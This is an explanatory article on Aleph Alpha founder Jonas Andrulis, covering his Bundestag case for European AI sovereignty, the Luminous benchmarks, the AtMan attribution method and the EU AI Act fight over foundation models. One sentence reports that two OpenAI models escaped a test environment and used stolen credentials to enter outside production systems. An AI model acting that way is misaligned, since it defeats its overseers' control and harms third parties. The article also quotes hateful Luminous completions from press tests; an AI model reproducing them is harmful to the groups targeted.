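# Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha on European AI sovereignty and the EU AI Act

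## Who Jonas Andrulis is and why he argued for European AI, 2019 to 2023

Jonas Andrulis is a German engineer and entrepreneur who founded the AI company Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg with Samuel Weinbach in 2019 and led it until the turn of 2026. The company developed its own large language models, called Luminous, for businesses and public authorities, not consumers. Lüber (2024), in *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base*, noted that people often called Aleph Alpha the German answer to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Andrulis became Germany's best-known advocate of European AI, and in 2023 he criticised the draft EU AI Act. Aleph Alpha changed its strategy in 2024 and later agreed to merge with the Canadian firm Cohere.

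### Career to 2019

Andrulis studied industrial engineering in Karlsruhe and wrote his thesis on Bayesian networks, statistical models of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. He then worked as a consultant on AI and modelling and founded two software companies. A biographical note to *Now we can't let ourselves be left behind* (2022), an interview by the Munich start-up centre UnternehmerTUM, describes both companies without naming them. The first planned and optimised logistics. The second, Pallas Ludens, worked on "human-in-the-loop" training, in which people label data for a learning system or check its output.

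In 2016 he joined Apple's Special Projects Group as a senior manager for AI research and development, according to 1E9's *Jonas Andrulis*, a speaker profile. Unternehmertag's *Jonas Andrulis*, a conference biography, adds that he later worked on AI research for Apple's Siri voice assistant. He left Apple after three years. One of the first things he built at Aleph Alpha was a language model that imitated Chancellor Angela Merkel's speech, he recalled in *Machines will be truly creative*, a podcast by the venture investor firstminute capital. OpenAI had not yet put GPT-3 on the market. He chose Heidelberg over Berlin or Munich largely because Karlsruhe and other strong technical universities are nearby, Lüber reports.

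### Foundation models and sovereign AI

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is the usual example. The developer bears the high cost of training once, and other firms then build products on the model, such as a translation service, a coding assistant or a tool for reading contracts. The final AI Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models.

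Sovereign AI broadly means AI that a country, authority or company can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. People who use the term disagree about what has to be under control, and Andrulis's own usage changed over the years. In 2022 he told UnternehmerTUM that technological sovereignty was "being able to shape one's own future in a self-determined way". He named two components, a say in the values that developers build into a model and control over the income it generates.

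Andrulis gave a different account of his customers' priorities on the firstminute capital podcast, recorded after GPT-4 came out. He said governments cared that Aleph Alpha was European, but many companies did not. Those companies wanted software that ran on their own premises, in any cloud and on different makes of chip. Any developer can meet that demand by handing over a copy of its model, but keeping the income in Europe requires a European developer. Much of the difficulty in his case for sovereignty comes from treating these two aims as one.

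### The case he put to the Bundestag in May 2023

Andrulis made the argument at greatest length for the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which held a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. Ten experts gave opening statements and then took questions from the parties. They included legal scholars, a labour researcher, the head of the German AI association and the federal data protection commissioner. In question 13 of a list sent out beforehand, the committee stated that nearly three quarters of large foundation models came from the United States and another fifteen per cent from China, and asked what politicians should do to stop Germany and Europe from becoming mere buyers.

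In his written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis argued that the internet, social media and mobile phones had each produced American giants with the money and staff to carry their lead into the next generation of technology. He wrote that generative AI was that next generation, and that those giants again controlled its leading teams. Former employees had meanwhile founded a second tier of start-ups, which American investors had funded with hundreds of millions. In Europe he saw only one supplier of base models of comparable size, his own company, which had 28 million euros, "three orders of magnitude" less than OpenAI.

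The figures roughly hold. UnternehmerTUM had reported the same 28 million a year earlier. For OpenAI, Andrulis wrote of 20 billion already allocated, without giving a currency or a source. That is about 700 times 28 million, a little short of the 1,000 that three orders of magnitude would mean. OpenAI may not have received all the money allocated to it, but even half would be more than 350 times 28 million. His claim to be alone in Europe is more open to dispute. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim record of the hearing, shows that the law professor Philipp Hacker mentioned two good French models, Mistral and Bloom. But Mistral was then a new company that had not released a model, and Bloom came out of an open research project, so the claim was fair as a statement about commercial suppliers.

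Andrulis expected that generative AI would soon carry out complex processes and operate ordinary software, and that it would cover everything people take in and type at a screen. His reason, given in his opening remarks, was that all intelligence can be traced back to some form of prediction, which is what these models do. On the podcast he also called humans "biological machines" and said he saw no fundamental limit to machine creativity. Because Germany and Europe owe their strength in trade to highly qualified knowledge workers, he considered such AI a direct threat to a substantial part of the economy within a few years.

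The technical half of this forecast has proved largely accurate. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, found an unknown security flaw and used stolen credentials to enter an outside organisation's production systems. This took a long series of steps on a computer, though he had a different kind of work in mind.

The economic half is less certain. Christian Kellermann, the labour researcher at the hearing, warned that studies of AI and employment rest on databases too crude to capture what people do at work, including the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. Andrulis did not predict mass unemployment. When the Christian Democrat Ronja Kemmer asked whether AI would replace workers or relieve them, he answered that it was bringing relief to a country short of labour, and that the human remained the "orchestrator" who takes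 responsibility. The danger he saw was that other economies would use the technology faster and better, and that Germany would no longer be a good option compared with other countries. He did not explain why orchestrating, which people also do largely at a screen, should be safe from a technology that covers all screen work.

Andrulis agreed that speed of adoption came first, and he wanted industry and public administration to lead it with European suppliers. A German machine builder could adopt an American model just as quickly, but he argued that a mere customer of foreign firms gives up operational independence, the ability to put its own values into practice, and the income. At the hearing he said that Europe needed a hand on the steering wheel, or better two. He added that American providers were pushing all their customers into cloud services and no longer disclosed how large their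 models were or how they worked. In writing he argued that a company can hardly use a system responsibly if it cannot trace how an important result comes about, or cannot run the system fail-safe on its own infrastructure.

Andrulis did not simply ask the state to pay for a German GPT-4 because he thought a single sovereign alternative would soon be out of date. GPT-5 was already in production, he wrote, and OpenAI might soon receive ten times as much money again. He argued that Europe needed strong, lasting commercial companies that could keep the best researchers and take responsibility for the technology beyond any one version. In his view, partnerships between state and industry could help at particular points but could not keep up on their own. The sums under discussion support his argument. Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the AI association, called 300 million euros for computing infrastructure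 a good start, but that was only 1.5 per cent of the figure Andrulis gave for OpenAI.

The funding gap can also be used to argue against him. If Europe's only commercial supplier had one seven-hundredth of its rival's money, it had little chance of a lasting place at the top, and orders from German industry would have had to grow enormously to change that. Andrulis did not estimate how much demand it would take, but he thought the draft AI Act stood in the way. In much of his written answer, he complained that it was already making customers hesitate.

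### Whether dependence calls for a European model

Even if dependence is dangerous, a European foundation model is only one of several remedies. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Andrulis used the looser term "open source", and he conceded in his statement that more such models would appear and that they would get better.

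An open-weight model provides nearly all the operational independence he asked for. Nobody can switch off a copy that runs in a company's own data centre, but the company has no claim on the next version. If the developer stops publishing, the copy keeps working but slowly falls behind. His point about lasting structures is strong here, because it supports keeping the ability to build models somewhere in Europe as insurance. Whether each ministry and car maker must therefore buy the European product is a separate question. At the hearing, Rothe and the AI policy expert Catelijne Muller shared his worry but drew a different conclusion. Rothe wanted investment in training open models according to European values, and Muller wanted investment in the skills to build open alternatives to OpenAI.

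His position on values was less settled than the written statement suggests. He told firstminute capital that ChatGPT gave "a very Californian answer" to controversial questions, partly because of its training data and partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had deliberately collected preferences to steer it. Aleph Alpha had trained its model in five European languages, and he mentioned one customer who used GPT-3 for English and Aleph Alpha's model for German and French. This is one anecdote from the seller, but it points to a real weakness of American models at the time. Still, he thought he should not force his own ideology on customers, and he did not propose replacing Californian values with European ones. If a customer wanted an AI that insulted its staff all day, that was the customer's responsibility. This approach requires customers to have enough access to the model to adjust it, which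 a European developer can provide, but so can anyone who publishes weights.

Competition between many suppliers is a weaker safeguard. If customers can switch, it protects them against high prices and one company's whims, but it helps little if all the suppliers answer to the same foreign government. Andrulis also doubted that competition would last. In January 2024 he warned that the large technology companies could come to dominate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024), and asked policymakers to support smaller firms. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, had warned at the hearing that providers could reserve the right to discontinue a service without notice, even though whole companies might soon depend on it. She wanted lawmakers to examine whether such contract terms were fair, a remedy that doesn't require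 a European model.

Neither open weights nor competition can answer his remaining argument, which is about income. Europe needs its own model makers if the profits from AI go to the companies that make the models, but if they go mainly to those that use models well, cheap foreign models would serve German industry better than expensive domestic ones. Andrulis never estimated the split, and his emphasis on getting the technology into use fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was asking German buyers to favour European suppliers and, by his own count, Aleph Alpha was the only one.

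Even that supplier would not have been fully independent. Hacker pointed out that anyone who wanted to train a large model in Germany had to rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or apply to the research centre in Jülich, which had little to spare.

### AI's dangers and the calls for a pause

The risks Andrulis named were social and political. On the podcast he cited estimates that this industrial revolution was moving two or three times as fast as earlier ones, too fast for people and institutions to adapt comfortably. He worried about democracy, the weakest members of society, and huge companies so far ahead of regulation that parties and authorities had not noticed what they were doing. In the same period, he was asking parliament to keep regulation as light as possible. The two positions are compatible if rules mainly burden small firms, as he believed, but his worry about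 huge companies is also a reason to regulate more.

Andrulis also wrote that Europe's civil society, schools, press and politics needed support to shape the change, because the development "cannot be stopped or slowed by us", only shaped to some degree. If "us" meant Germany or Europe acting alone, this was hard to dispute, since American and Chinese developers produced almost nine tenths of the large models. Others that spring were contesting the broader claim that no one could stop or slow it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the letter as quoted by the broadcaster DW.

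Some supporters of a pause also wanted Europe to develop its own AI. Holger Hoos, a leading AI researcher in Germany, signed the letter and also called for European investment in the Humboldt Foundation's interview *Europe must invest in AI*. He hoped to use the pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. Muller similarly told the Bundestag committee that hardly anyone had known of these tools a few months before, so society could wait until developers had dealt with the risks.

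By July 2026 the leading companies no longer treated the pace as fixed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of a new letter, told Fortune that the companies wanted the option to pause later, with a third party's backing, but did not want a pause now. That counts against the broad reading of Andrulis's claim but not the narrow one, since the option would belong to the leading companies.

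A week after the hearing, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among some 350 signatories of a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reported. Nobody had asked Andrulis about existential risk at the hearing, and he had not raised it. He discussed it in Andrulis and Butcher's *When worlds collide*, an undated conversation at a developers' conference. According to the organiser's short summary, he considered it less pressing than the rapid disruption of knowledge work and the difficulty of adapting values and institutions.

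## The Luminous models and the promise of explainable AI, 2021 to 2023

Before Luminous, Aleph Alpha built a model that takes in pictures as well as text. In *MAGMA*, Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021) started from an existing language model and trained small added layers, called adapters, that let it write about any mix of images and words. MAGMA set a new best score on OKVQA, a test of questions about pictures, after training on about 0.2 per cent as many examples as SimVLM, a rival model.

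Aleph Alpha released the first Luminous models in April 2022 and the largest, luminous-supreme, in August, according to The Decoder's *A German AI startup just might have a GPT-4 competitor this year*. The smallest, luminous-base, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), luminous-extended has 30 billion and luminous-supreme has 70 billion. The company trained them on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish text, using about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest and 588 billion for the largest. Training luminous-supreme took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is a fortieth of the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Aleph Alpha opened its own data centre, alpha ONE, in September 2022, according to the timeline in its *Get in touch with our Press Team*.

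### The comparison with GPT-3

On 16 February 2023, Aleph Alpha's press release *Luminous* (2023) announced that a European model was for the first time "on par with the world's leading AI language models", at less than half their size. The evidence is in Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks*, which used a public test kit from the research collective EleutherAI and gave the models no worked examples. On most tasks, the kit gives several possible answers and counts the one the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. A few tasks require the exact answer. The 16 core tasks cover common sense, reading comprehension, factual recall, word meaning and whether one statement follows from another. Aleph Alpha then tested its own models and davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3, on 12 more tasks.

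| Model | Parameters | Average, 16 tasks (%) | Average, 28 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous-base | 13 billion | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| Luminous-extended | 30 billion | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| Luminous-supreme | 70 billion | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 52.2 | – |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 49.3 | – |

Luminous-supreme's narrow lead over davinci on 28 tasks depends on one task, MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Luminous-supreme scored 65.4 on it and davinci 39.5. Without MRPC, davinci leads by 49.1 to 48.7. It is still fair to say that the two models performed about equally, which is an achievement for a company with 28 million euros, since Luminous-supreme is smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

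The comparison does not establish parity with "the world's leading" models. Davinci dated from 2020, and the comparison left out the versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and was selling by February 2023. It also left out ChatGPT, which had been public for more than two months by then. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. All 28 tasks are in English, so the scores do not show how well the models handle other European languages, which Andrulis presented as one of their strengths.

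### Tests by outsiders

In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues at Stanford (2023) tested all three Luminous models and 28 others on a broader range of tasks in *HELM Lite*. The tasks included competition mathematics, legal reasoning, American medical exam questions and translation into English from five languages, among them German and French. They gave each model five worked examples first. They ranked the models by how often each beat another, and GPT-4 came top. Yi, a model with 34 billion parameters, less than half as many as luminous-supreme, scored highest on questions about stories. This showed that other developers could now also get strong results from a small model.

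The software vendor VIER tested luminous-base on a typical office task, sorting customers' emails into seven kinds of request. For three of the seven, the F1 value, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was below 0.75. VIER said this meant that roughly one in four emails assigned to a category did not belong there, and one in four that did belong was missed. It concluded that the model would have considerable difficulty with the task without further training. Luminous-base was the smallest Luminous model, so the result is weak evidence about luminous-supreme.

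The press tests of late 2023 did more damage. Journalists tried Luminous in the Playground, the company's public test page. The output disparaged Muslims and women and offered arguments in favour of Hitler, according to *Aleph Alpha Europe's KI Luminous in criticism*, a summary of their findings by the fact-checking site Mimikama. The IT news site Golem had typed in unfinished sentences, according to *Heidelberg AI sees gays as “perpetrators”* (2023). Luminous completed one, which stated that Hitler had positive effects "because", by saying that he had brought the Germans together. It completed another, "Gay men should", by saying that they should see themselves no longer as victims but as perpetrators.

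The Hitler prompt was leading, since a language model without further tuning continues whatever text it gets and the prompt's wording already presupposed the answer. The prompt about gay men did not, but the answer was still hateful. Neither summary says how often such answers occurred or how another model responded to the same prompts, so the tests show that Luminous could produce this material but not that it was worse than its rivals.

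Aleph Alpha replied that it served companies and organisations, not end users, and it adjusted its filters, Mimikama reported. By then its website used the term "sovereign AI" instead of "European values". The reply is only partly convincing, because a business that builds a chatbot on the model will have the same problem. VIER's *Luminous Supreme Control* warned that even this version, which Aleph Alpha had tuned to follow instructions, needed more tuning before use in a chat, to prevent discriminatory answers. Hahn's *Control AI* reported that the company had done its tuning automatically, without human feedback. That spared customers the kind of steering Andrulis disliked in ChatGPT, but it probably also left the model more likely to reproduce the worst text from the internet.

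### Why Andrulis wanted traceable results

Luminous was also unreliable on facts. On TriviaQA, a quiz that a model must answer from memory, luminous-supreme gave the exact answer 37.7 per cent of the time and davinci 40.9 per cent. On 13 April 2023 Aleph Alpha presented a function as a remedy for plausible but wrong answers. It was meant to show the source of each answer and to withhold answers without a matching trustworthy source. Andrulis said customers often had valuable, verified internal knowledge, and that the company could now ensure an assistant used only this knowledge and always gave the context.

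Six weeks later he explained the principle behind the product to the Bundestag committee, arguing that responsible use requires traceable results and control over where the system runs. In question 14, the committee asked what the developers of foundation models should have to tell firms further down the supply chain. Andrulis conceded that deep learning inherently involves some uncertainty, and compared the models to humans, whom nobody can predict or trace with certainty either. But he said that a firm using generative AI, above all in a high-risk area, must be able to live up to its responsibility. To do so, it needs to know the supplier's methods and be able to inspect and shape the environment in which the system runs.

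The comparison with humans weakens the argument, because companies already answer for employees whose reasoning they cannot trace. They rely on training, supervision and second opinions, and could likewise test an AI system and check its output. In his favour, a firm can question an employee afterwards, and a model may repeat one error in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Traceability is therefore valuable for responsible use, but not required.

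Andrulis did not want the law to require it of developers in the form then under discussion. In the same statement, he listed a draft duty to design foundation models for "interpretability" and other qualities among those whose cost small companies could not foresee. Luminous was not open to public inspection either. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, noted that the company's website offered a fair amount of documentation but that the model could not be found.

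### How AtMan works

The company's method for tracing results is called AtMan, short for attention manipulation. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, start from the way a language model reads. For each token, the model computes attention scores that determine how much it draws on every earlier token. AtMan weakens the scores for one token throughout the model and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. It then does the same for the next token, and so on through the input. The weakening is a multiplication:

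H′ₖᵢ = (1 − f) · Hₖᵢ

Here Hₖᵢ is the score with which position k attends to token i, and f is the strength of the suppression, which the researchers set at 0.9. A tenth of the score remains. The influence of token i is the resulting change in the loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original output:

Iᵢ = L₋ᵢ − L, where L = −log p(output)

The explanation is the list of these values for all tokens. In the paper's example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the output is "fries". The initial loss is 1.72, and "burgers" is the most influential word, with a score of 14.2.

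AtMan can also suppress a whole sentence at a time. In a hypothetical example, a pump manual states that the warranty lasts two years and that delivery takes six weeks. When asked about the warranty, the model answers "two years" with a probability of 0.80.

| Suppressed piece (invented example) | Probability of "two years" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence on the warranty | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| The question | 0.40 | 0.69 |
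| Sentence on delivery | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The first influence is the natural logarithm of 0.80 divided by 0.05. The software would highlight the warranty sentence, and an employee could read it to check the answer.

If the manual stated the warranty twice, the model could still find the answer in one sentence when the other was suppressed, so both might get importance scores close to zero. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens that the model represents in a similar way, in proportion to their similarity, once it exceeds 0.7. This matters most for images, where one object covers many tokens. Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, so the token keeps some weight, and a token with a negative score gains attention. Deiseroth and colleagues found subtracting from the scores more natural in principle, but it did not give the best results when they combined it with the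 similarity rule.

They tested AtMan on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions whose answers people have marked in a paragraph of text. They measured precision, the share of a method's total relevance that falls on the marked words. AtMan scored 73.7 per cent. The best rival, a method by Chefer and colleagues that works backwards through the model from the output, scored 72.7 and had slightly better recall. Two older methods of that type scored about 50. On photographs, using the MAGMA model, AtMan led 65.5 to 60.5.

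AtMan's greater advantage was that it needed hardly any more memory than running the model. Methods that work backwards through the model needed more than twice as much, and Chefer's could not handle a model of 34 billion parameters within 80 gigabytes. In a realistic test, however, AtMan took about ten times as much computing time as Chefer's method. A company that serves a large model to customers might well accept the extra computing time to save memory.

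### How far the explanations can be trusted

A method scores well on SQuAD if it highlights the words that people consider the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether the model relied on those words. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both on Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with 350 SQuAD questions. To test faithfulness, they hid words from the model, once starting with those a method ranked lowest and once with those it ranked highest. If the ranking is right, hiding the top words should impair the model's answers far more.

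| Method | Finding the marked answer | Faithfulness (gap in answer similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS (by Lan and colleagues) | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AtMan did much better than chance at finding the answer, but its ranking was only a little more faithful than a random one. AtMan also cut the average speed on long texts by 78 per cent, because it needs a separate run for every token. Suppressing whole sentences instead of single tokens would reduce the slowdown.

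Lan and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they had to adapt AtMan's code to a model it was not written for. But they had no such stake in AttnLRP, a method that works backwards through the model, and it beat AtMan almost as clearly as their own did. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that AttnLRP had also come out ahead in an earlier comparison that included AtMan. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in faithfulness tests where the size of the scores decides how much text the model keeps, a method can do better merely because more text remains. This problem should not affect AtMan's result, because Lan and colleagues removed words by rank.

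A more basic difficulty is whether the intervention itself is valid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only for a stated type of intervention, such as masking a word. The explanation's scores must predict the intervention's effect, and the intervention must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. Methods that alter the input usually fail this second condition, so they may measure how the model reacts to unfamiliar input. Deiseroth and colleagues argued that AtMan avoids the problem because it changes only the attention to the tokens and not their content. But an ordinary model was not trained with attention scores cut to a tenth in every layer either, so the objection still applies to AtMan, though less strongly.

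Even a perfectly faithful ranking would only show which input mattered. If the pump's manual is out of date and the warranty now lasts three years, the warranty sentence still gets an influence of 2.77 and the answer is still wrong. The ranking also does not show how the model got from the sentence to the answer, so it cannot reveal whether the model misread the passage. AtMan is therefore most useful where a person can check a short answer against a trusted document, the case Andrulis described in April 2023. For answers that the document does not support, the paper gives one example, which is thin evidence for a product that was supposed to withhold such answers. When the model was asked how many wheels a bicycle has, with an employment contract as the source, AtMan did not identify any passage as the origin of the answer.

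AtMan needs access to a model's attention scores, so customers of a closed cloud service cannot use it unless the provider builds it in. This supports Andrulis's complaint about American suppliers. But AtMan can also work on open-weight American models. Aleph Alpha's researchers published their code and ran AtMan on GPT-J, and Lan and colleagues ran it on Llama.

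## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. A system that screens job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face hardly any. Foundation models did not fit this approach, because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to screen applicants or write birthday invitations. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament therefore added requirements for the models themselves. Its committees approved the text on 11 May 2023, and the full chamber followed in June. The Act then went to the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agree on the final text of a law.

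### What Article 28b required

Parliament put the new duties in Article 28b, which applied to every foundation model regardless of its developer's size. *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (Hacker, 2023) named Luminous alongside GPT-4 as an example of a foundation model. Developers had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to involve independent experts and document any risks that remained. They also had to check their training data, particularly for bias, and keep the model suitably reliable, interpretable and secure throughout its life. Firms that built on the model were entitled to technical documentation and clear instructions.

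Developers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, take precautions against output that broke EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Hacker concluded that the risk duties effectively put every foundation model in the high-risk class.

### Andrulis's objections

In his statement to the Bundestag committee that May, Andrulis complained that the draft was full of "undefined legal terms". Article 28b, for example, relied on "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable". Standards bodies, then supervisory authorities and competitors, would have to work out what such terms meant, and the European Court of Justice would take several more years to clarify them. Customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations, he wrote, so the draft was creating work for companies before it became law. The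 complaint was fair, but EU product safety law generally leaves the details to technical standards, and precise rules written in 2023 would have suited only the models that existed then.

He then asked how a small or medium-sized company was supposed to prove that it had reduced risks to democracy and the environment. It would need in-house or outside experts in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost he called unforeseeable and did not estimate. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025) reports a later study by the German AI association and the investor General Catalyst, which found that complying with the final Act could cost a start-up 200,000 euros a year. Both organisations had an interest in a high figure. That sum is less than one per cent of the 28 million euros Aleph Alpha had raised by May 2023, but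 it would be a heavy burden for a firm with ten employees.

Andrulis was also not surprised that rich foreign corporations were calling for strict regulation. In his view, they had enough lawyers to meet any demand for documentation and to fight over the rules in court, while start-ups did not. Hacker also expected that only wealthy companies, such as Google, would be able to comply with strict duties for all models.

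Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, reported that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft then lobbied heavily against Parliament's obligations from June 2023. They may have wanted regulation in general and disliked this version of it, but they would have had little reason to fight Article 28b if it had mainly protected them from competitors.

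### Applications or models

Andrulis wanted the law to focus on the responsible and safe use of foundation models and leave copyright, data protection and climate protection to other laws. Hacker argued more fully for regulating applications. He wrote that manufacturers have to meet aerospace standards only for screws that go into spacecraft. A developer who had to assess a general model in advance would need to imagine every possible use, including many that no customer would attempt. Most of that work would be wasted, and measures that help in a hospital may be useless in a bank.

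But some faults arise in the model, and the firms that use it cannot repair them. Suppose a small software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a model it has bought. The law makes the company responsible for any discrimination by the tool, but only the model's developer knows what was in the training data. If the law regulates applications alone, the company has a duty it cannot fulfil. Each such company would also have to run checks that the developer could have run once.

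Hacker therefore proposed minimum standards for every model, including rules on training data, cybersecurity and transparency, and would have tied formal risk management to high-risk uses. Companies further down the supply chain would have had a right to the information they needed to comply.

Andrulis was closer to this position than the slogan "regulate applications, not models" suggests. He had told the same committee that firms can use AI responsibly only if the supplier discloses its methods. Voluntary disclosure would satisfy that condition, but a small customer has little power to demand it from OpenAI. His priority of getting AI into German industry quickly also supports placing some duties on developers, because Germany had very few companies that trained large models and many that might use them.

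### From the Spanish tiers to the December agreement

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise for the trilogue meeting of 24 October 2023. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by training compute, would have additional duties. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

Aleph Alpha responded the same day in a joint statement with the European AI Forum, an industry association, and two other AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the signatories accepted tiers but wanted to sort models by openness. All developers would have to document their models, training data, known risks and environmental impact, test for weaknesses internally, and cooperate with the authorities. Those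 who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would also have to let approved outsiders test the models before release, set up a system for reducing risks, and undergo independent audits after release.

These were substantial concessions. In May, Andrulis had warned against excessive documentation of training data and said that climate protection belonged in other laws. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the company's lobby papers, obtained by the German transparency organisation LobbyControl. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insisted in them that lawmakers should regulate only applications, not models. The company may have taken one position in public and another with ministers, or it may have changed its mind, since Corporate Europe Observatory gives no date for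 the papers. The joint statement was also a compromise among its signatories, who offered it as "a possible middle ground".

The October proposal also included a broad exception, making publication "subject to issues of intellectual property rights" and business secrets. The signatories did not explain how much a developer could withhold and still count as open.

The talks broke down around 10 November (accounts differ on the exact day), when France and Germany, with Italy's support, rejected binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would commit to a code of conduct and publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, but would face no penalties at first. At a press briefing held by the Science Media Center (2023) on 7 December, one expert objected that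 a company could leave a voluntary scheme when it lost interest, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk, and that the authorities could not then act against it.

The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a session of some 36 hours. The final Act took something from each side:

| Duty | Article 28b | Statement of 24 October | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models, with exceptions for open-source ones |
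| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | System required for closed models | Models with systemic risk |
| Involving outside experts | All models | Closed models | Not compulsory |

At the briefing, the expert expected the German, French and Italian opposition to fail, but Corporate Europe Observatory later judged that it had largely succeeded. Both were partly right. The three governments did not get self-regulation, since even small developers now have binding duties, but most developers do not have to carry out the risk assessments that Andrulis had considered unaffordable.

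### Compute, capability and Luminous

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can change this threshold and can also classify models below it as carrying systemic risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024.

Luminous-supreme stayed far below it. The six operations per parameter per token in the usual estimate consist of about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it:

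6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (588 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Aleph Alpha would have needed to train this model on about 24 trillion tokens, instead of 588 billion, to reach the threshold. The same estimate for luminous-base, with about 400 billion tokens, gives 3.1 × 10²², or 0.3 per cent of the threshold.

In their October statement, Aleph Alpha and its partners had rejected such a threshold, writing that there was "no correlation" between a certain number of FLOPS and a model's capabilities. Aleph Alpha's own benchmarks contradict this. Luminous-supreme took about eight times as much compute as luminous-base and scored 49.3 per cent on the 28 tasks, against 44.0 for the smaller model. Luminous-extended came between them in size and score. Researchers at OpenAI had described the same pattern across many models in 2020.

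The signatories also explained FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the threshold counts all the operations in a training run. They added that the figure generally related to CPUs rather than GPUs, although developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar chips.

A weaker version of their claim holds up. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because data quality and training method also matter. BLOOM took more than three times as much compute as luminous-extended but scored lower on the 16 core tasks. As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same capability, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, as the signatories warned. A model's danger also depends on who uses it and for what.

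Still, a developer can calculate training compute before release, and the figure is hard to dispute. Openness is a worse guide to danger. Unlike a closed model, an open one cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it, yet the October proposal would have exempted its developer from outside testing.

The threshold also benefited Aleph Alpha. The company had not published Luminous, so its own proposal would probably have subjected it to outside testing and regular audits, unless the exception for business secrets applied. The final Act requires neither for a model of that size. The threshold also addresses much of Andrulis's complaint about small firms, since any company that can pay for 10²⁵ operations of training can also pay for legal advice.

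### How much influence Aleph Alpha had

Aleph Alpha had remarkable access to the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August Andrulis met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. For comparison, Eschmann and Lange (2024), in LobbyControl's *Lobbyreport 2024*, considered it intensive lobbying when three forestry associations had 14 meetings with two ministries in all of 2023 about a reform of forest law. Some of those meetings were with less senior officials.

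Aleph Alpha declared spending between 30,001 and 40,000 euros on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government in 2023, with staff equivalent to 0.35 full-time posts, according to its entry in the official Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025). Microsoft's German subsidiary had declared 3.05 million euros for its 2021–22 financial year, at least 76 times as much.

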